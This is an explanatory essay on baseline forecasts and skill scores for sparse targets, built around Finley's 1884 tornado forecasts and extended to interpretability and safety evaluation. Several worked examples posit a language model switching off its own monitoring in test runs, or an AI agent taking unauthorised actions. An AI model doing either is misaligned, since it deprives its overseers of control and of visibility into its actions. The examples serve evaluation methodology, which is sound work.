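# Choosing baseline forecasts for evaluating predictors of sparse targets

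## Why a predictor of a rare event needs a reference forecast

Forecast verification means judging forecasts by comparing them with what later happened. This is difficult when the target is sparse, meaning that it takes one value, often zero or "no", in the great majority of cases. A forecast that never changes can then be right nearly every time. A trained predictor's score therefore means little without the score of a *reference forecast* to compare it with, usually a simple forecast that takes no skill to make. Weather forecasters argued about this in 1884, over tornadoes. Researchers now face the same problem in predicting when one unit of a neural network will activate, or how often a language model will misbehave.

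### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he used surface weather maps to declare conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. The declarations generally covered eight hours, though some in May covered sixteen. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, treats the declarations as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" and pools the three months into one table.

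| Forecast | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the share of forecasts that came true, which over the whole table is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could do better without "any study of the meteorological record", by forecasting "no tornado" for every district and every period. That forecast is wrong only in the 51 cases where a tornado occurred, so it is right in 2,752 of 2,803, or 98.2%. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the reply's friendly opening. Gilbert saw encouraging progress in Finley's work, but objected that Finley had counted forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence together, as if the two were equally difficult.

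In a letter to *Science* in August 1884, a writer who signed only as "G." said that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes all season and score 95%. Ebert and Milne (2022) quote the letter in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* and call the problem by its modern name, the accuracy paradox.

Gilbert also asked how many hits Finley would have had by luck. Someone who assigned 100 tornado forecasts at random to the 2,803 cases could expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8, to coincide with a tornado. Finley had 28, which Ebert and Milne put at a little over 15 times the chance figure. Gilbert, the logician C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle each built a measure that allows for luck. Finley scored 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142 on them, respectively, where a perfect forecaster would score 1. Wladimir Köppen, in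 Germany, preferred to look at what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado came after 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the others, so Finley's forecasts were clearly informative.

Part of the dispute was over what counted as a successful tornado forecast. Finley required a funnel cloud clearly inside the district, and he admitted that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the whole area. Unreported tornadoes went into the table as "no tornado", which raises the score of a forecaster who always predicts "no tornado". Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* examined the forecasts for June 1885, which had 8 successes, 32 false alarms and 13 misses. Hazen noted that one of Gilbert's measures gave them only 15%, and objected that it ignored how far outside a district a tornado had struck. His own method, which weighted tornadoes by distance, gave the same forecasts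 49%.

### Base rates and kinds of sparse target

The *base rate* is the share of cases in a stated population in which the event occurs. In Finley's data it is 51 / 2,803, or 1.8%, well under the 5% that Ebert and Milne cite as the usual limit for a rare event. The base rate depends on how the population is defined. The 1.8% is the chance for a single district in a single forecast period in the spring of 1884, and it would change with larger districts or longer periods. Hazen already distinguished the chance of a tornado on any day of the year from the chance on the fifty or so days when tornadoes are very likely.

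Nobody could have known the 1.8% frequency in March 1884. H. H. Clayton, at the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, complained in 1889 that Gilbert's measure took its frequencies from the period being tested instead of from earlier records. Murphy agrees, and adds that using frequencies from the test period understates skill, because it gives a forecaster no credit for seeing that this season will differ from past ones.

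Finley's target was a rare yes/no event. In interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, a similar target is whether a *feature* will be active on a given word. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers study because its activation may represent one concept. A feature for legal Latin, for example, would be inactive on nearly all text. In safety evaluation, the target might be whether a model will try to switch off its own monitoring during a test run.

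Other targets have several classes, one of which is far more common than the rest. An interpretability researcher might predict which of a dozen features is strongest on each word, when the same feature is strongest on nearly every word. A safety evaluator might sort a chatbot's answers to dangerous requests into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and find that almost all are refusals.

A sparse target can also be a quantity that is almost always zero, such as how strongly a feature activates on each word, or the number of unauthorised actions an AI agent takes in each run. Always forecasting zero can give a very small average error and still miss all the nonzero cases, which are the ones that matter.

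### Scores for probabilities

A *constant forecast* gives the same answer for every case, such as "no tornado" or "a 1.8% chance of a tornado". These two forecasts have the same accuracy, because any probability below one half counts as "no". They differ on two other scores, and for both scores lower is better.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With the probability fixed at the base rate, Finley's 2,803 cases give

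$$\frac{51 \times (1 - 0.0182)^2 + 2752 \times 0.0182^2}{2803} = 0.0179$$

and a constant forecast of zero gives 51 / 2,803, or 0.0182. The score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, though Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so that his version runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the yes/no form in common use now. Anyone who takes a reference value from an older publication has to check which version it is.

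*Log loss* is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same constant forecast of 1.8%, with natural logarithms, it is

$$-\frac{51 \times \ln 0.0182 + 2752 \times \ln 0.9818}{2803} = 0.091$$

Log loss is infinite for the constant forecast of zero, because that forecast assigned zero probability to 51 tornadoes that occurred. Log loss therefore separates the two constant forecasts completely, whereas their Brier scores are nearly equal. This suggests that the score and the reference forecast should be chosen together.

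Both are *proper scores*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if stating her true belief gives a forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. Suppose she believes that the chance of a tornado is 2%. If she says 2%, her expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02², which is 0.0196. If she says 0% it is 0.0200, and if she says 10% it is 0.0260. Lower scores are better, so she does best by stating her belief, though the differences are small when the probability is this low.

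Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster can expect to be right 98% of the time whether she says 0%, 2% or 40%, because all three count as predicting that it won't happen. Accuracy therefore gives her no reason to work out which of these probabilities she believes. Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". He pointed out that under his score, a forecaster with no skill does best by stating the climatological probabilities. Under accuracy, she does best by always predicting the most common class.

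### The skill score

Clayton's rule of 1889 was that a weather forecast begins to have value once it beats the success one could get by stating well-known facts about the local climate. The *skill score* turns this into a number. In the general form that Gneiting and Raftery give, it is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{reference score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{reference score}}$$

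A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast that only equals the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. The formula works whether high or low scores are good. For the Brier score and log loss, where perfection is 0, it shortens to one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score. (When events are few the result can mislead, because the denominator is then often small.)

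The usual references in meteorology are climatology, the long-run average for the place and season, and persistence, the forecast that the next value will equal the latest observation. The Glossary of Meteorology's *skill* entry describes both as involving no analysis of the day's weather pattern. For a rare yes/no event scored by accuracy, climatology amounts to always forecasting "no". Finley was right 2,708 times, while always forecasting "no" would have been right 2,752 times and a perfect forecaster 2,803 times. His skill is therefore (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51, or −0.86.

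That figure pools four rather different sets of forecasts. The table below gives the skill of each, calculated from Finley's published monthly counts.

| Forecasts | Cases | "Tornado" forecasts (correct) | Tornadoes | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of "never" | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 771 | 43 (6) | 13 | 94.3% | 98.3% | −2.38 |
| April, 8 hours | 934 | 25 (11) | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% | −0.21 |
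| May, 8 hours | 558 | 10 (8) | 14 | 98.6% | 97.5% | +0.43 |
| May, 16 hours | 540 | 22 (3) | 10 | 95.2% | 98.1% | −1.60 |
| All | 2,803 | 100 (28) | 51 | 96.6% | 98.2% | −0.86 |

Gilbert claimed that "never" beat Finley in each of the published periods. That holds for each month as a whole, but Finley won in the eight-hour forecasts for May, with 550 correct against 544. Each month he issued fewer eight-hour tornado forecasts and a larger share of them came true. This could easily be luck rather than learning, since the best group had only ten such forecasts. His eight-hour accuracy looks about the same in April (98.2%) and May (98.6%), but the April figure is below the reference and the May figure is above it.

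### Information that the score missed

Finley's skill was −0.86 even though he had 15 times as many hits as chance would give, partly because the metric is based on accuracy. His 100 tornado forecasts were right in 28 cases and wrong in 72, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than "never" would have. A "tornado" forecast raises expected accuracy only where the chance of a tornado is above one half, and in the districts he picked it was about 28%. A forecaster who knew exactly that chance and nothing else would still have got the best accuracy by never forecasting a tornado.

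Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, but few people living in a tornado's path would agree. If a miss is more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm, Finley's forecasts do better than "never" on the pooled table. Murphy recounts that Nichols made the general point in 1890 that the more an event matters, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning.

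The reference forecast matters as much as the metric. If accuracy is still the metric but the reference is someone who issues 100 tornado forecasts at random, that person can expect about 2,655.6 correct forecasts, and Finley's skill becomes (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6), or +0.36. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from Australian weather researchers, reports this as a 36% improvement on random chance. But a person with no information would score higher by never forecasting a tornado, and JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, says that random chance is usually not the best forecast to compare with. The +0.36 is therefore good evidence that Finley's forecasts carried information, but no evidence that they beat the best an uninformed person could do on this metric.

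The two results come closer together when Finley's forecasts are scored as probabilities. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, his Brier score is 95 / 2,803, or 0.0339, nearly twice the 0.0179 of the constant 1.8% forecast, and his skill is −0.90. If "tornado" instead means 28% and "no tornado" means 0.9%, the frequencies in Köppen's table, his Brier score falls to 0.0153 and his skill rises to +0.14. (This matches Doolittle's 0.142 because his measure is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is mathematically the same as the skill here.) Finley could not have quoted the 28% and 0.9% in advance, since they come from the outcomes themselves, so the +0.14 probably overstates his skill somewhat. But both calculations use the same weather maps, districts and tornadoes, and a judge who saw only the −0.90 would have missed his real but modest ability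 to tell dangerous districts from safe ones.

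## Finding the best constant forecast for the loss in use

The best constant forecast for Finley's data was "never" when scored by accuracy, but a constant 1.8% when scored by log loss, under which "never" received the worst possible score. Each *loss* (a score for which lower is better) has its own best constant, and using one loss's best constant with another may produce a reference that almost any predictor can beat.

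### Deriving the constants

Suppose a forecaster must give the same number $c$ for every case of a quantity $Y$ whose mean is $\mu$. Her expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - c)^2$$

She cannot change the variance, and the other part is zero when $c = \mu$. The mean is therefore the best constant for squared error, and its score is the variance.

The Brier score is the squared error for an outcome coded 0 or 1. The outcome's mean is the base rate $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the best constant probability is $p$, which scores $p(1-p)$. Any other constant $q$ scores $(q-p)^2$ more.

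The expected log loss of a constant $q$ is $-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which again gives $q = p$. The score at that point is

$$-p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p)$$

This is the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

It is no accident that both probability scores lead to the base rate. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, restates a theorem that Savage proved in 1971. Under mild conditions, the mean is always the best forecast under a loss if and only if the loss for forecast $x$ and outcome $y$ has the form

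$$\phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. For a yes/no event, the last two terms on average subtract the height at $p$ of the line that touches the curve at $x$. A convex curve never lies below such a line, so that height is greatest, and the loss smallest, when the line touches the curve at $p$ itself. Proper scores for yes/no events all have this form, so no constant can beat the base rate on any of them.

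For absolute error, the best constant is the median. Raising the constant by a small step increases the error by that step for every case at or below the constant and reduces it by the same step for every case above, so raising it lowers the total error as long as more than half of the cases lie above it. If more than half of the cases are zero, the median is zero, however large the others are.

For accuracy the answer is simplest, since a constant class is right exactly as often as that class occurs.

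| Loss or score | Best constant | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | Variance |
| Brier score | Base rate $p$ | $p(1-p)$ |
| Log loss | Base rate $p$ | Entropy |
| Absolute error | Median | Mean distance from the median |
| Accuracy | Most common class | That class's share |

(Losses that measure error relative to the size of the outcome or the forecast have different best constants again.)

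### An event with a 1% base rate

Suppose a language model tries to switch off its own monitoring in 1% of test runs. Five constant forecasts of that event score as follows.

| Constant probability | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
| 0.01 (the base rate) | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.070 |
| 0 ("never") | 0.0100 | infinite |

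A constant forecast of 0.5 is a bad reference for a rare event, even though it may seem the natural choice for someone who knows nothing. Measured against it, a constant forecast of 0 has a Brier skill of 96%.

As with Finley's data, the choice between "never" and the base rate matters little for the Brier score and a great deal for log loss. It changes the Brier skill of any predictor that at least matches the base rate by at most one percentage point. Much software avoids an infinite log loss by replacing a zero forecast with a tiny positive probability, but then the score of "never" depends on the probability the programmer chose. The score is 0.138 with one in a million and 0.345 with one in a quadrillion. A predictor with a log loss of 0.10 would beat both, even though its loss is nearly twice that of the base rate.

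### Absolute error and the forecast of zero

If a quantity, such as how strongly a feature activates on each word, is 0 in 95% of cases and 10 in the rest, its mean is 0.5 and its median is 0.

| Constant | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 (the mean) | 0.95 | 4.75 |

The mean forecast does slightly better than the zero forecast under squared error, but under absolute error the zero forecast has little more than half the error of the mean. If an evaluator scores by absolute error and uses the mean as the reference, a predictor that always predicts zero gets a skill of 47%.

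Using real information can also make the absolute error worse. Suppose that half of the words come from legal documents, where the feature activates on 10% of words, and that it never activates anywhere else. A forecaster who knows which documents are legal, and forecasts the mean for each kind, gives 1 for legal words and 0 for the others. Her squared error is 4.50, better than any constant. Her absolute error is 0.90, much worse than the 0.50 from always forecasting zero. If she forecast medians instead, to suit absolute error, she would also forecast zero every time, because the median for legal words is zero. Under absolute error, a forecast above zero reduces the expected error only where the chance of a nonzero outcome is above one half. Accuracy has the same threshold, and Finley's tornado warnings fell short of it.

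Businesses face this problem with *intermittent demand*, the demand for goods such as spare parts that sell in only a few periods. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) says that on such data the zero forecast will always be among the most accurate by mean absolute error. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, judged several standard measures of this type "inherently unsuitable for count data". Some of them divide the absolute error by a typical sales figure so that products with different volumes can be compared, but dividing every error by the same number does not change which forecast is best.

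Kolassa (2022), in *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*, adds that the median of a total usually differs from the total of the medians. With a sparse target the gap can be large. If each of 100 runs of an AI agent has an independent 5% chance of one unauthorised action, the best forecast under absolute error is zero for every run, so the forecasts sum to zero, but the median number of actions over all 100 runs is 5. The mean of a total does equal the total of the means, so an evaluator who cares about totals has good reason to prefer squared error.

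Gneiting shows that a better-informed forecaster can score worse when the forecast doesn't match the loss. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and forecast its true mean for each day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a lower squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). A third forecaster, who had the same knowledge but forecast each day's median, had an absolute error of 0.86.

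Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for forecasts must either announce the loss in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean, and use a loss that suits it. Naming the quantity is probably safer on a sparse target, because announcing absolute error would lead well-informed forecasters to answer zero nearly everywhere, and the evaluator would learn little about what they know. In the 2016 paper, Kolassa proposes asking for the whole probability distribution (the probability of zero sales, of one sale, and so on) and applying a proper score to it. Absolute error is still a suitable loss if the harm from a mistake is proportional to its size, and zero may then be the right forecast to act on.

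### Several classes

With more than two classes, the best constant for a proper score is the *class-frequency forecast*, which gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests, partly answers 5% and fully answers 5%. The table compares the class-frequency forecast with two others that an evaluator might choose. The Brier score here is Brier's original version, summed over the classes.

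| Constant forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each class | 33% (ties broken at random) | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| 100% refusal | 90% | 0.200 | infinite |
| 90%, 5% and 5% | 90% | 0.185 | 0.394 |

A classifier can beat the uniform forecast and still do worse than the class frequencies. In a three-class example, a classifier with a log loss of 0.50 has a skill of 54% against the uniform forecast but −27% against the class frequencies, so forecasting those frequencies every time would give better probabilities. The uniform forecast is tempting because its log loss is always the logarithm of the number of classes, which takes no data to work out.

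### Estimating the constant

The forecaster must know the constant beforehand, so it normally comes from training data. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow this practice in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They had a language model write simple predictors for 36 tasks from published scientific studies, then measured how much of the gap between a "trivial predictor" and the published deep-learning model each one closed. Their trivial predictor is a fixed rule or a constant, such as the most common class or the average value in the training set.

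The mean would be the wrong constant forecast for a sparse quantity under absolute error. For the quantity that is 0 or 10, forecasting the mean gives an absolute error of 0.95, while forecasting zero gives 0.50. Suppose a published model has an error of 0.40 and a simple model has 0.45. The simple model then achieves 91% of the published model's improvement over the mean forecast, but only 50% of its improvement over the zero forecast.

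An *oracle constant* is the constant that scores best on the test set itself. No forecaster could have known it in advance, and Clayton made the same objection to the frequencies in Gilbert's measure. For accuracy, the oracle constant and the training constant are the same whenever the same class is more common in both sets, which is nearly always true of a sparse target. For probability scores they differ a little. If 10 of 1,000 training cases and 15 of 1,000 test cases are events, the training constant of 1.0% has a log loss of 0.0790 on the test set, and the oracle constant of 1.5% has 0.0779. A predictor that scores 0.0785 beats the training constant but loses to the oracle constant. Beating an oracle constant is therefore good evidence for a predictor, while losing to one is only weak evidence against it.

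In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) use a constant to examine an apparent success. A harness is everything around a language model with fixed weights that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the program that reads its answers. A general model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.203 on a set of multiple-choice questions about ageing. Two harnesses found by an automated search raised this to 0.540 and 0.545, gains of about 34 points.

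The strongest constant label on the same test set scored 0.539. On the mortality questions, where that label was "Yes", the model answered "Yes" in 94.6% and 98.2% of readable answers with the two harnesses, up from 16.2% before. At least on those questions, the search seems to have led the model to give the constant answer. This was an oracle constant, chosen using the test labels, so the comparison put the harnesses at a slight disadvantage. In a later study, Xu and Chen chose the constant from the search data, and it was also the most common label in the test data.

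Rare events cause a further difficulty, because the training data may contain none. The training frequency is then zero, and the first event in the test set makes the log loss infinite. The usual remedy is to *smooth* the estimate. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event, so that $k$ events in $n$ cases give a constant of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If 500 training cases contain no events, adding one event and one non-event to the counts gives a constant forecast of 1/502, or 0.20%. Another common rule adds half an event and half a non-event, which gives 0.10%. If two events then occur in 500 test cases, these constants have log losses of 0.0269 and 0.0286, compared with 0.0261 for the oracle constant of 0.4%, the event rate in the test cases. Without smoothing, the forecast would be zero and its log loss would be infinite. The evaluator should pick a rule before seeing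 any test results, because choosing afterwards would allow them to pick the weaker baseline. With several classes, the first rule adds one to each class's count. Medians and most common classes need no smoothing.

The rate can also change between training and test. Suppose it rises from 1% to 5%. On the test data, the training constant has a log loss of 0.240, while a constant 5% has a log loss of 0.199. A forecaster who predicted the rise but could not tell one case from another would have a skill of 17% against the training constant. By Murphy's argument about unusual seasons, she deserves credit for this. But if the question is whether she can tell dangerous cases from safe ones, the oracle constant is the better baseline, and her skill against it is zero. It is probably best to report skill against both constants.

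Sometimes the evaluator changes the rate by adding events until they make up half of the test set, so that there are enough to study. The training constant of 1% then scores 2.308 on log loss. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.693, a skill of 70% relative to the training constant, without knowing anything about any case. The right constant here is the rate the evaluator built into the test set. The evaluator chose that rate in advance and can tell the forecasters what it is, so it is not an oracle constant in the objectionable sense.

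### The Dutch Draw

The best constant is easy to derive for the losses above, but evaluators of yes/no classifiers use dozens of other metrics. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) offers a general method. Suppose a test set contains $P$ events. A Dutch Draw classifier picks a fraction $\theta$ of the cases at random, labels them "yes", and labels the rest "no". On average, $\theta P$ of the "yes" labels are correct, and for most metrics the expected score follows from that number. The baseline is the expected score at the best value of $\theta$.

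For accuracy the expected score is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)(M-P) + \theta P}{M}$$

Expected accuracy is a straight line in $\theta$, so its maximum is at one end. When events are the minority, that end is $\theta = 0$, or "never". Gilbert's imaginary forecaster, who issues 100 tornado warnings at random, is a Dutch Draw classifier with $\theta$ = 100/2,803 and an expected accuracy of 94.7%. The baseline under the recipe is instead "never", with an accuracy of 98.2%.

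The best baseline differs for other metrics. For precision, the share of "yes" labels that prove right, any random labelling with at least one "yes" has an expected score equal to the base rate. Finley's precision was 28%, compared with a baseline of 1.8%. For recall, the share of events that the classifier catches, labelling everything "yes" earns a perfect 1, so high recall alone is not evidence of skill. Labelling everything "yes" is also the best baseline for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In most cases, the best baseline always, or almost always, gives the same answer.

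van de Bijl and colleagues tried the baseline on a data set of 303 heart patients, with five standard learning algorithms at their default settings. Two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, fell below it on several metrics, including the F-score. The authors treat such a result as a major warning sign. In this instance it might be bad luck, since the test set was a tenth of the data, or about 30 patients.

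*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) shows that no method that ignores the inputs can have a better expected score than the best Dutch Draw, provided that the test cases are randomly shuffled first and the metric ignores their order. Under these conditions, any two lists with the same number of "yes" labels have the same expected score, so only that number matters, and the Dutch Draw tries every possible number. The shuffle is needed because one of the possible fixed lists of labels matches the unshuffled test set perfectly.

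The proof covers only labels, which matters for sparse targets. Under log loss, a single wrong label makes the loss infinite, so every draw is useless, and under the Brier score the base rate still slightly beats the best draw. The recipe also requires some knowledge of the test set. For accuracy, one only needs to know whether events are the minority, which Pries and colleagues suggest judging from training data or expert opinion. They leave problems with several classes open, though van de Bijl and colleagues expect that always predicting a single class will usually be best there too. A score above the baseline is also not a measure of how hard it was to achieve, since a little information might be enough to raise a score from 0.5 to 0.9. Because the proof assumes shuffled cases, it does not cover forecasters who use the order of events, such as one who repeats the latest outcome.

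## When a constant is too weak: group frequencies, last values and simple models

A constant forecast ignores readily available facts. An evaluator usually knows which place, product or test environment a case comes from, and often what happened there last time. If a trained predictor beats the constant only by using these facts, a much simpler method would have done as well. The usual reference forecasts follow, roughly from weakest to strongest.

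| Reference | What the forecaster needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | The overall frequency in past data | 2% for every case |
| Group-frequency forecast | The past frequency in each group | 1% in one test environment, 30% in another |
| Last-value forecast | The latest outcome for the same place or system | No deaths last month, so none next month |
| Mixture of frequency and last value | How closely successive outcomes are related | 50% after an event, 1% otherwise |
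| Simple fitted model | A few inputs and some training cases | A regression on one variable |
| Existing forecast | Access to a market, a panel or the system now in use | The latest market price |

The order is only rough. On a sparse target, the last-value forecast can score worse than a constant, and a regression fitted to a few events can score worse than both, so it helps to test several baselines on past data before choosing one.

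### Information available at forecast time

Clayton objected to frequencies calculated from the test period, and his objection applies to every reference in the table. A reference may use only information that was available when the forecast was due.

Last-value forecasts need some care with dates. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, describe a competition to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts, both by country and by cells of a map grid about 55 km across. Entrants forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. A last-value forecast on the same terms has to repeat April's count for every month, and that count is three months old for the first month and fourteen months old for the last. Repeating the previous month's count instead would give the reference forecast information that no entrant had. The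 organisers also released a draft, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), as something like a pre-analysis plan, with the forecasting models on public record before the forecast window opened.

Revised data cause a less obvious leak. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) compared language models with markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models on 4,974 yes/no questions. They used the latest market price at or before the forecast date and, for US economic series, the figures as they stood on that date, because statistical agencies often revise them later. They let an earlier question inform the method only once its answer was known. Each language model had a knowledge cutoff at least 31 days before the forecast date, but Tiwari and colleagues concede that this cannot prove that the training data contained no outcomes.

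### Group frequencies and false skill

Suppose a language model misbehaves in 1% of runs in test environment A and 30% of runs in environment B, and the test set has equally many runs from each. A forecaster reads only the name of the environment and predicts that environment's rate. The pooled base rate is 15.5%, and the Brier scores are as follows.

| Environment | Event rate | Brier score of a constant 15.5% | Brier score of the group rate |
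|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.0309 | 0.0099 |
| B | 30% | 0.2310 | 0.2100 |
| Both | 15.5% | 0.1310 | 0.1100 |

Her skill against the pooled constant is 1 − 0.1100/0.1310, or 0.16 (0.23 with log loss). She also appears to rank cases well, with an *area under the ROC curve* of 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. About 97% of the events come from B and 59% of the non-events from A, so she ranks 57% of such pairs correctly, ranks 1% wrongly and ties on the other 42%. But within either environment she gives every run the same probability, so she cannot tell dangerous runs from safe ones there, and her skill is zero and her area 0.5.

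The source of the 0.16 is easy to find. If group $k$ has event rate $p_k$ and the pooled rate is $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{mean of } p_k(1-p_k) + \text{variance of } p_k$$

The left side is the score of the pooled constant, and the mean on the right is the score of the group rates. They differ by the variance of the rates, here 0.145², or 0.0210. This difference grows as the group rates spread out, whether or not anyone gets better at forecasting.

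Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed the effect with two imaginary islands. Each day's temperature was a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other. The forecasts were independent draws from the same distributions, so they contained only the local climate, and their Brier skill for the event "above zero" should have been zero. But when Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 simulated days from each island, this skill rose steadily with $\alpha$. So did the equitable threat score, which rates yes/no forecasts after allowing for chance hits, and the skill derived from the ROC curve.

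Real forecasts showed the same inflation. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts for more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States. When they pooled the forecasts into one table, the equitable threat score was about 0.415. When they sorted the map into six categories by how often such rain falls, scored each category separately and averaged the results by area, the score fell to about 0.28.

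Whether the extra skill is false depends on how the forecasts will be used. The forecaster's 1% and 30% can help someone decide which environments to monitor, but not which runs to stop within an environment. If everyone already knows the rates, reproducing them should not count towards a trained predictor's skill.

Using group rates as the reference removes the false skill, but the pooled figure may still mostly reflect one group. Group A contributes 0.0099 to the pooled reference score and B contributes 0.2100, so B makes up 95% of it. A predictor with a skill of 0.5 in A and none in B would have a pooled skill of 0.02, while one with no skill in A and 0.5 in B would have 0.48. Hamill and Juras suggest computing the skill within each group and averaging, which gives 0.25 in both cases. Averaging seems better if the rare events matter as much as the common ones, though the result will be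 noisy if a group has very few events.

They also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for instance as rain above the local 95th percentile. That rarely helps with a sparse target, because the 95th percentile of something that is zero 99% of the time is zero. More usefully, they suggest running the reference forecast through the scoring code first to check that it gets the expected no-skill result. In the example above, this check would have returned 0.16 and exposed the problem.

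The evaluator must also decide how finely to divide the cases. Finer groups make a stronger reference, until they contain too few past events to give reliable rates. Hamill and Juras stopped at six categories because more of them hardly changed the score. For small groups, a common remedy is to move the group's rate towards the overall rate. Tiwari and colleagues do this with the weights they give to different forecasters, and the same formula works for frequencies: a group with $n$ past cases gets

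$$\frac{n}{n+50} \times \text{group rate} + \frac{50}{n+50} \times \text{overall rate}$$

A group with no events in 50 cases and an overall rate of 2% would then get a forecast of 1%. The constant 50 is a judgement, and the evaluator should fix it in advance. (In forecasts of misbehaviour by language models, the natural groups are often kinds of failure, each with its own frequency.)

A predictor that loses to group frequencies has not been shown to improve on the group label, which anyone can read, but it may still have information about individual cases. Suppose that in environment A it gives 10% to half of the runs, which include all the misbehaviour, and 5% to the rest. The true rates are 2% and 0%. Its Brier skill against a constant forecast of 1%, the group's frequency, is −0.44, because both probabilities are far too high. But its area under the ROC curve within the group is 0.75,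 so rejecting it on skill alone would discard a usable warning.

### Last values and mixtures

When cases come in order, the latest outcome is often informative. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, starts from the principle, which he says forecasters generally accept, that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. He complains that verifiers had long ignored what this implies, although meteorologists had worked out more than thirty years earlier when climatology beats persistence, and that a weighted mixture beats both.

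Suppose a series has a stable variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $r$ between its latest known value and the value to be forecast.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Long-run mean | $\sigma^2$ |
| Last value | $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ |
| Best mixture: $r$ × last value + $(1-r)$ × mean | $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$ |

The last value has a lower error than the mean only if $r$ is above one half. When $r$ is exactly one half, their errors are equal and the mixture's error is 25% lower. A forecaster with an error of 0.70$\sigma^2$ then has a skill of 0.30 against the mean or the last value, but only 0.07 against the mixture. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if verifiers adopted the mixture as their baseline.

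For a sparse yes/no target, the mixture forecasts the event's frequency after an event or its frequency after a non-event, depending on the last value. Suppose a system has a fault on 2% of days, and half of all fault days are followed by another fault day.

| Forecast | After a fault | After no fault | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
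| Last value | 100% | 0% | 0.0200 | infinite |
| Mixture | 50% | 1.0% | 0.0149 | 0.070 |

A trained predictor with a Brier score of 0.0160 has a skill of 0.18 against the base rate, 0.20 against the last value and −0.07 against the mixture. Reporting only the first two figures would make it look useful, even though the mixture does better with just a record of yesterday's faults and two frequencies.

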